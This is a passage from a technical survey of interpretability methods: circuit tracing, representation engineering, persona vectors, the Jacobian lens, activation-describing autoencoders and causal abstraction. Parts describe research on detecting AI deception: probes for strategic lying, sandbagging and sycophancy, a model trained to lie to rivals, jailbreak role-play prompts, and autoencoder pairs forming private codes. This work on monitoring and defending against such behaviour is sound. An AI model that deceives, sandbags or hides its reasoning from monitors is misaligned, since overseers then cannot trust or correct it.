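Circuits that pass through MLP layers are harder to trace. An SAE feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on another depends on whatever else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with transcoders. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP, and the connections between its features are fixed weights.

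Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

predicted MLP output at layer *n* = sum over layers *k* ≤ *n* of (**W**ₖ→ₙ × **a**ₖ)

Here **a**ₖ holds the activations of the features that read at layer *k*, and **W**ₖ→ₙ holds what each of them adds at layer *n*. When they replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model this way, its most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They also trained a version with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

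Since a stand-in that agrees with the model half the time is not good enough, they correct it separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes", and hold the attention patterns (how much each head takes from each token) at their values in the real run. The output now matches the model's exactly on that prompt. This also makes direct effects between features simple to calculate:

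effect of feature *s* on feature *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it adds 3 to that feature's input. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects, from the words of the prompt to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune 90% of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group similar features by hand.

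Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

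The graph describes the stand-in, so they checked the graph with experiments on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

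However, these tests are coarse. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, push suppressed features well below zero, and choose the layer where the intervention has the largest effect. The results are good evidence for a Texas step, but weaker evidence for the finer details of the graph. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since worked together to replicate and extend the work, and Neuronpedia published the results.

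### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to determine precisely. They note that their published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They chose the prompts themselves, so the rate could be quite different for someone investigating an unexpected failure.

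The method's largest gap is probably attention. It holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why a head attended there. This leaves out what makes the induction head interesting. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Haiku's graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show that the preceding "Aunt" mattered. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might be seen as a step backward, since older methods could explain induction heads.

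Error nodes are another gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs or meaning of their own, so researchers cannot trace a circuit back past them. In one test, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This failure matters because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose.

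The graphs also show only active features, though a feature's absence can matter. In Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer a question are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, which the graph doesn't show.

Finally, the stand-in may reach the right output by a different route from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual sparsity penalties can favour this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but such an error would produce direct connections like those from Dallas to Austin. That shortcut is therefore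 less certain than the Texas step, which Lindsey and colleagues tested in the original model.

The neuron-based tracing of Arora and colleagues avoids this risk because it uses no stand-in, but its results may be harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and graph quality, although Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs instead.

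### Chinchilla and the problem of scale

Two years before the Anthropic work, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether patching would work on a large model. Much of the best-known circuit research had used two-layer transformers or the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studied how Chinchilla finds the letter that goes with the right answer to a multiple-choice question, leaving aside how it knows the answer. It used questions from six subjects in which the model did well. Finding the letter is harder for a language model than it sounds. On the full benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter version got 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the largest got 68%.

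They narrowed the last stage of the computation to 45 nodes (32 heads and 13 MLP layers). Copying all 45 from one question's run into another's recovered most of the model's performance. Some heads move information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. Others, which they called "correct letter" heads, use this information to attend to the option's letter and copy it into the answer.

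Establishing what information the correct letter heads use was much harder. They evidently use something like position in a list, but also something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues built a compressed version of the heads that worked as well as the full one when the options were labelled A, B, C and D. If the heads represented only "the Nth item in a list", changing the letters should not matter, but with random letters such as O, E, B and P the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The two nodes with the largest direct effects also had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not satisfactorily explain why. They called the manual work "very labor intensive" and wanted more of it automated.

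So the tools for finding the relevant parts worked on a large model, but the explanation of what those parts did remained incomplete, even for a task as narrow as choosing a letter. The newer method did not fully replace the older one. Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for a multiple-choice question left out how Haiku selected the correct option, because that step depended on attention.

### One circuit per task or one per prompt

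Automated methods have since removed much of the manual searching. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start with one head attending from one token to another. They list what every earlier part of the model wrote to those tokens' residual streams and split it into the directions the head is sensitive to. Then they remove the most influential contributions one at a time until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are what caused the head to attend there. They trace the circuit backwards by repeating this for the heads that wrote those contributions. The method needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, and it explains the attention that attribution graphs hold fixed.

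They tested it on a standard task in which a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit varied with the prompt, depending heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 Small and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. A single circuit for the whole task may therefore combine several mechanisms.

The circuits are also small enough to inspect. In Gemma-2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, they had on average 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 under an earlier version of the method. Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe what each edge carried and checked whether the description fitted the edge's strongest examples better than random text. On this lenient test, 63% of edges passed in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model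 did worst, which is discouraging, but the three models differ in many other ways, so size may not be the reason.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, treat dependence on the prompt as a defect to remove, because patching can find different circuits for the same task depending on which corrupted prompts a researcher chooses. Their method instead uses paraphrases of each example. For each paraphrase, they compute the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. They average the gradients over each example's paraphrases, find the directions that different examples have in common, and rank heads and MLP weight matrices by their share in those directions. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, the top ten heads all belonged to the circuit that researchers had already worked out by hand.

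If Franco and colleagues are right that different wordings use different mechanisms, averaging over paraphrases could hide those differences. A task-level circuit may be enough to describe what a model usually does, but someone investigating one bad answer needs the circuit for that prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, both more than 400 times smaller than Chinchilla, so it is too early to say automation has solved the problem of scale.

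### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried changing the network to make it easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

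One circuit, with just 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the sign of that signal determines which mark the model writes.

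Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit provides stronger evidence, because they used it to predict mistakes. The model must close a list with either one bracket or two. One of its attention heads estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The average falls as the text gets longer, so a long nested list should produce the same low value as a flat one. When they tested long nested lists, the model did close them with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

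Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

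They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers.

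The small circuits also may not show what the sparse models really do. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the models' "true computations". Gao and colleagues had shown that a circuit could do its task with all other nodes fixed at their averages, and that the model did badly without the circuit. But their search rewards any small set of nodes that can do the task, even one that might not do it the way the whole model does. They acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test.

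*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the claim that weight-sparse models are easier to interpret, but it does not answer Drori's objection, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

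## Reading and steering concepts in whole patterns of activity

Once top-down researchers have found a direction in a layer's activations for a concept such as honesty, they can use it to detect the concept in new text (reading) or push activations along it to change what the model does (steering). Zou and colleagues named this approach representation engineering (RepE) in 2023, and many later studies use variations of their method.

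### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou and colleagues call their basic reading procedure Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), and they compare it to brain scanning. It works like this:

1. **Design contrasting stimuli.** For a concept, put each example into a template that asks about it, such as "The amount of truthfulness is". For a behaviour, such as lying, give the model the same material under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.
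2. **Collect activations.** For a concept, record them at the last token of the template, just before the model would answer. For a behaviour, record them at every token of the response.
3. **Take differences.** Pair the examples and subtract one activation vector from the other. Whatever the two have in common, such as their topic, mostly cancels out.
4. **Find the main direction.** Run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. This first principal component is the "reading vector", **v**.
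5. **Score new inputs.** Take the dot product of **v** and the new activation.

Zou and colleagues can find the direction without labels, but they use some labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true".

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and a researcher records these activations:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 5) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
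| 2 | (6, 3) | (2, −1) | (4, 4) |

PCA starts by subtracting the average of the points. Here the average difference is (3, 4), which is what the two pairs share. Subtracting it would leave (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the main direction would be (1, 0), which describes how the pairs differ from each other and is unrelated to honesty. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The points become (2, 4) and (−4, −4), with an average of (−1, 0). Subtracting that average leaves (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which both lie along **v** = (0.6, 0.8).

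A new activation of (3, 6) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6, while (4, 0) scores 2.4. The honest examples score 6.4 and 6.0 and the dishonest ones 2.0 and 0.4, so the researcher would classify (3, 6) as honest and (4, 0) as dishonest.

A simpler method is to subtract the average dishonest activation from the average honest one. This gives (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4), the same direction as before. In a real layer with thousands of dimensions, difference of means and PCA can give different directions. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, prefer difference of means for abstract concepts, because the direction of greatest spread may reflect wording or sentence structure. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that regression on labelled examples produced vectors that could steer a model's personality, but singular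 value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, did not.

Neither method distinguishes honesty from the presence of an instruction to mislead. If the second coordinate in the example tracked the word "dishonest" in the instruction, **v** would have most of its weight on that coordinate and still separate all four examples perfectly.

### Steering, and four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues use three operations to change an activation **r**, scaling **v** to set the strength:

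- **Adding a vector:** **r**′ = **r** ± **v**. Every activation moves the same way.
- **Conditional amplification:** **r**′ = **r** + sign(**r** · **v**) **v**. Each activation moves further towards the side it is already on.
- **Projection:** **r**′ = **r** − (**r** · **v** / ‖**v**‖²) **v**. This removes whatever part of the activation lies along **v**.

The activation (4, 0) scored 2.4. Adding 4**v** to it gives (6.4, 3.2), which scores 6.4, as high as the most honest example. Projecting out **v** instead gives (2.56, −1.92), which scores zero.

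A reading vector pushes every input the same way, so Zou and colleagues also tried contrast vectors. They run the current input under two opposing prompts and use the difference between the resulting activations. This steers more strongly but needs over three times as much computation. Training a small add-on to the model's weights to reproduce the effect can avoid most of the extra computation.

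They recommend four kinds of test for a direction:

- **Correlation:** Does the score predict the concept, including in data unlike the training examples?
- **Manipulation:** Does strengthening or weakening the direction change the model's behaviour?
- **Termination:** Does removing it make the model worse at tasks that need the concept? If so, the direction is necessary.
- **Recovery:** If researchers remove the concept completely and put back only this direction, does performance return? If so, it is sufficient.

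They ran the first three tests on directions for utility (how desirable a situation is) in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, found the direction that predicted utility most accurately, but steering with that direction had little or no effect on the model's output. A direction can therefore predict a concept accurately even if the model doesn't use it. Difference of means did best overall.

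### The TruthfulQA result

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard way to score its multiple-choice version is to treat the option the model rates as the most likely text as its answer. Zou and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-Chat models of three sizes averaged 32.3% on this measure. When they instead chose the option that scored highest along a truthfulness direction, the average rose to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which of three small sets of examples they used to find the direction. They concluded that the models often knew the right answer but did not give it, which they called dishonesty.

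However, the models averaged 47.2% when Zou and colleagues asked them to rate the truthfulness of each option in words. More than half of the improvement over standard scoring was therefore available without looking inside the models. "Dishonesty" also seems too strong, because a model can rate a popular myth as likely text without asserting it. The steering result is harder to dismiss. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the reading vector raised the standard score from 35.9% to 42.4%, and contrast vectors raised it to 54.0%. The models date from 2023, so these figures now matter mainly as the first large demonstration of the method.

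In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, their lie detector responded when a model honestly reported a bad grade but mentioned that it might be tempting to "say that I did better". The direction used by the detector apparently tracked the topic of lying as well as the act.

### Do truth directions generalise?

Later researchers tested whether a direction found with one kind of falsehood detects others. They mostly used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that the probe had not seen in training.

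Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found more mixed results in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe generally worked on the other four. But the probes did little better than guessing (about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

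A probe trained on every kind of example together did well on all of them. A general truth direction therefore exists, but researchers who train on only one kind of truth may not find it. The model may not use it much, since steering along it made answers slightly worse, while steering along narrower directions helped.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had similar trouble with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe, trained on role-played deception, scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The model's activations did contain the relevant information, since probes trained directly on each test's data scored 0.87 to 0.95. Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, had a language model describe each one, and kept the 19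 that seemed most likely to apply beyond role-play. This raised the weaker insider-trading score to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only to 0.662.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how a probe can end up tracking the wrong thing. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained such a probe on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. With rivals, the probe scored 0.006, getting the truth almost exactly backwards, which suggests it was tracking the required answer.

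Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, with about twice as many training examples, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The earlier score alone therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. A failed truth probe is weak evidence of concealment. The experiment also doesn't show what the model believes, because the prompt states the secret number and the probes may only be reading a copy of it.

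Testing on a new subject does not necessarily expose this kind of error. *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie probe for a small Qwen model transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template, which was the same throughout. Shou and Guan check for this sort of problem with a placebo. Their study of how models represent jealousy includes an irrelevant factor, whether the events happen on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If the weekday also seemed to drive the model's judgments of jealousy, they would have reason to distrust the method.

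### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Runjin Chen and colleagues also used difference of means to study a model's character when they introduced persona vectors in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the user describes a trait in ordinary language, and an automated system produces responses with and without it, then takes the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Developers can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait during conversations or look for training data likely to strengthen it. They can also subtract the vector to suppress a trait that further training introduced by accident.

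A trait's vector depends partly on how researchers bring out the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in training and last through later stages, but that different prompts emphasise different facets of the same persona. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in open-weight models and finds that the standard contrast doesn't always work. A trait such as "evil" may behave like any other persona in one model and like a safety rule in another, where the researchers had to find the vector another way.

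Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped many characters at once in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under five different prompts per role, for 1,200 responses each. They used a language model to remove responses that did not fit the role. They then averaged activations separately for responses that fully took on the role and for those in which the model still identified itself as an AI. A role could therefore produce two vectors, and they ran PCA on 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model.

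In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and analyst, and the model's default persona was close to the reviewer end. The Assistant Axis is defined more directly, as the average activation of the default persona minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles. At each model's middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

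They then followed simulated conversations along the axis. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation **h** only when its score on the axis **v** falls below a threshold τ:

**h**′ = **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

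For example, if **v** is (0.6, 0.8), **h** is (4, 0) and τ is 5, the score is 2.4, which is 2.6 below τ. Capping adds 2.6**v** to **h**, giving (5.56, 2.08), which scores exactly 5. An activation that scored 6 would stay the same.

In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses to "jailbreak" prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. These prompts ask the model to play a character willing to break its rules. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same evaluations, so the results probably overstate how well capping works.

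The axis measures distance from the default persona, not harmfulness. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. How far a role had moved the model along the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next turn. The direction also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a separate Assistant vector for each language and found that average similarity to the English vector was 0.918 for languages with plentiful training data, but only 0.713 for those with little. A monitor built in English may therefore work less well in other languages.

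### The Jacobian lens

Persona vectors depend on a contrast between two sets of examples. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds directions by their effect on what the model might say. The company introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of positions:

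**J**ℓ = average of (∂**h**final,t′ / ∂**h**ℓ,t), for every position t′ at or after t

Here **h**ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and **h**final,t′ is the stream at the end of the model, at position t′. Multiplying an activation by **J**ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The Jacobian is averaged over many prompts because an activation might raise a word's score on a single prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the final step directly, but it works poorly in earlier layers.

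One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens returns "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 two-step questions like this, such a swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

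Swapping "spider" for "ant" might have worked because the "ant" direction already contained a little of the answer "6". The researchers tested this possibility by making swaps at different depths in the model. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it worked out "8".

The researchers define the J-space as the activations they can build by adding a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space part of the activations accounts for less than 10% of their variation, but it has a large effect on some tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was answering questions about a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

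They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once while most processing happens separately. The resemblance is partly a result of the method, since the lens picks out directions connected with words the model might output. The stronger evidence is that these directions also affect reasoning that never appears in the model's output.

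The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. In the first third of the layers it returns mostly noise, though the paper can't fully rule out meaningful content there that the lens fails to pick up. Other researchers have tried to improve the early-layer readings with the R-lens, which changes how the Jacobians are calculated. Ayonrinde and Lindsey built on this in October 2026 with the J++ lens. They group similar activations, fit a Jacobian to each group and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

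### Models that describe activations

A list of single words can be hard to interpret, so some researchers train language models to describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. They train the pair to reduce the reconstruction error and report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

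FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. The untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Like other top-down work, the method treats the whole activation as its unit, but it doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance.

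The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, as if the user were really a native speaker of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

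But the verbalizer also produces fabricated claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 version has an accuracy of 64% for claims about the theme of a text, 28% for claims about people or things in it, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs over several tokens.

The training objective does not prevent false descriptions, because the reconstructor can use any text that reliably varies with the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by starting training from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The trained pair reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal pair, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal pair, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training.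 Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, which may explain much of the reconstruction.

False wording could also act as a private code between the two copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, because reconstruction barely got worse when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such pairs consistently developed private codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

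Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the descriptions by having a language model reward true statements and penalise false ones. They did this only in the last 50 rounds of training because doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. They also showed that the descriptions can contain information a model doesn't readily report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself.

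They were less successful at identifying the causes of a model's behaviour. In one test, they gave Qwen3-8B a misleading hint and used the descriptions to judge whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under different circumstances.

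## Checking a high-level account against a network's parts

Top-down researchers may find a direction for a concept without knowing what the model does with it. Bottom-up work can identify a circuit but leave its function unclear. Causal abstraction is the main formal method for connecting the two approaches. A researcher writes a small algorithm and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables. They then check whether changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part. In terms of Marr's levels, this tests whether the network implements a particular algorithm.

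*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the method to the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to implement a computation. Early answers required only some mapping between the system's states and the algorithm's. Critics objected that almost any object would then implement almost any algorithm. Causal abstraction is stricter because the mapping must also hold when someone intervenes on the system.

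### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it works in two steps:

S = x + y

output = S + z

Correct answers are no evidence that the network computes S, because adding y and z first would give the same totals. The researcher therefore uses an interchange intervention, which needs a base input and a source input. Here the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 7, 5).

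1. **Change the algorithm.** On the source, S is 4 + 7 = 11. Run the algorithm on the base, but set S to 11. The output is 11 + 3 = 14.
2. **Change the network.** Use activation patching to copy the part that supposedly holds S from the source run into the base run.
3. **Compare.** The hypothesis passes if the network also outputs 14.

The algorithm specifies in advance exactly what the patched network should output. If the part holds something else, the network gives a different number:

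| What the part really holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| y | 11 |
| z | 8 |
| y + z | 13 |
| x + y | 14 |
| The final total | 16 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. If they agree on 920 of 1,000 pairs, the IIA is 0.92. Some of these agreements may mean very little. With (2, 1, 5) as the source, for example, S is 3 in both runs, so the correct answer stays at 6 and swapping even a part that does nothing would count as agreement. Researchers therefore need to know what score a meaningless match would get.

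### Learning where the variable is

A variable may be spread across several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and z along (−0.8, 0.6). The activations are (−0.6, 4.2) for the base and (2.6, 11.8) for the source. A later layer adds the values along these two directions. Replacing only the base's S with the source's would give 14. Although the layer contains S, swapping only the first neuron gives 5.36, and swapping only the second gives 16.64.

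Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others introduced in 2023, learns the right directions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the basic operation as rotating, swapping and rotating back:

1. Multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix **R**. In the example, the right rotation turns the base into (3, 3) and the source into (11, 5), so the first coordinate is S and the second is z.
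2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, giving (11, 3).
3. Rotate back, giving (4.2, 10.6), and let the network finish its computation. It outputs 14.
4. During training, compare the output with the algorithm's and adjust **R** to reduce the error. Repeat over many pairs, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

The researcher chooses the algorithm in advance, then trains the rotation to make the algorithm fit the network as well as possible. A good fit on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence, and the researcher has to test the rotation on new pairs.

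### How Alpaca compares prices

Wu, Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply this approach to a large general-purpose language model, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an amount fell between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and the model answered correctly 85% of the time. Their version of DAS also learned how many dimensions each variable needed.

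They tested four algorithms and compared each with the score from a random rotation:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
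| Bracket identity | The pair of prices as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms fit much better than the others. They can both fit well without contradiction, because the second only adds detail to the first. Each successful variable took up only 5–10% of the representation.

The match also held in new situations. A rotation trained on prices between $5.49 and $8.49 worked equally well between $2.51 and $5.51, with an IIA of about 0.95. Other rotations still scored 0.83 when Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the instruction, and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

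They also ran the search on an untrained LLaMA with random weights, which could not do the task. The search found matches with an IIA of up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. The IIA of every match fell to zero on the tests with new prices, contexts and answer words. This control is the best reason to take the Alpaca result seriously, though the study covers only one simple task in a model that is now old and small. Researchers still use the method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses causal abstraction to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the months, and concludes that it uses base-10 addition.

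### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

More than one hypothesis may pass the check. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. One is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which gives the same answers but has different intermediate variables.

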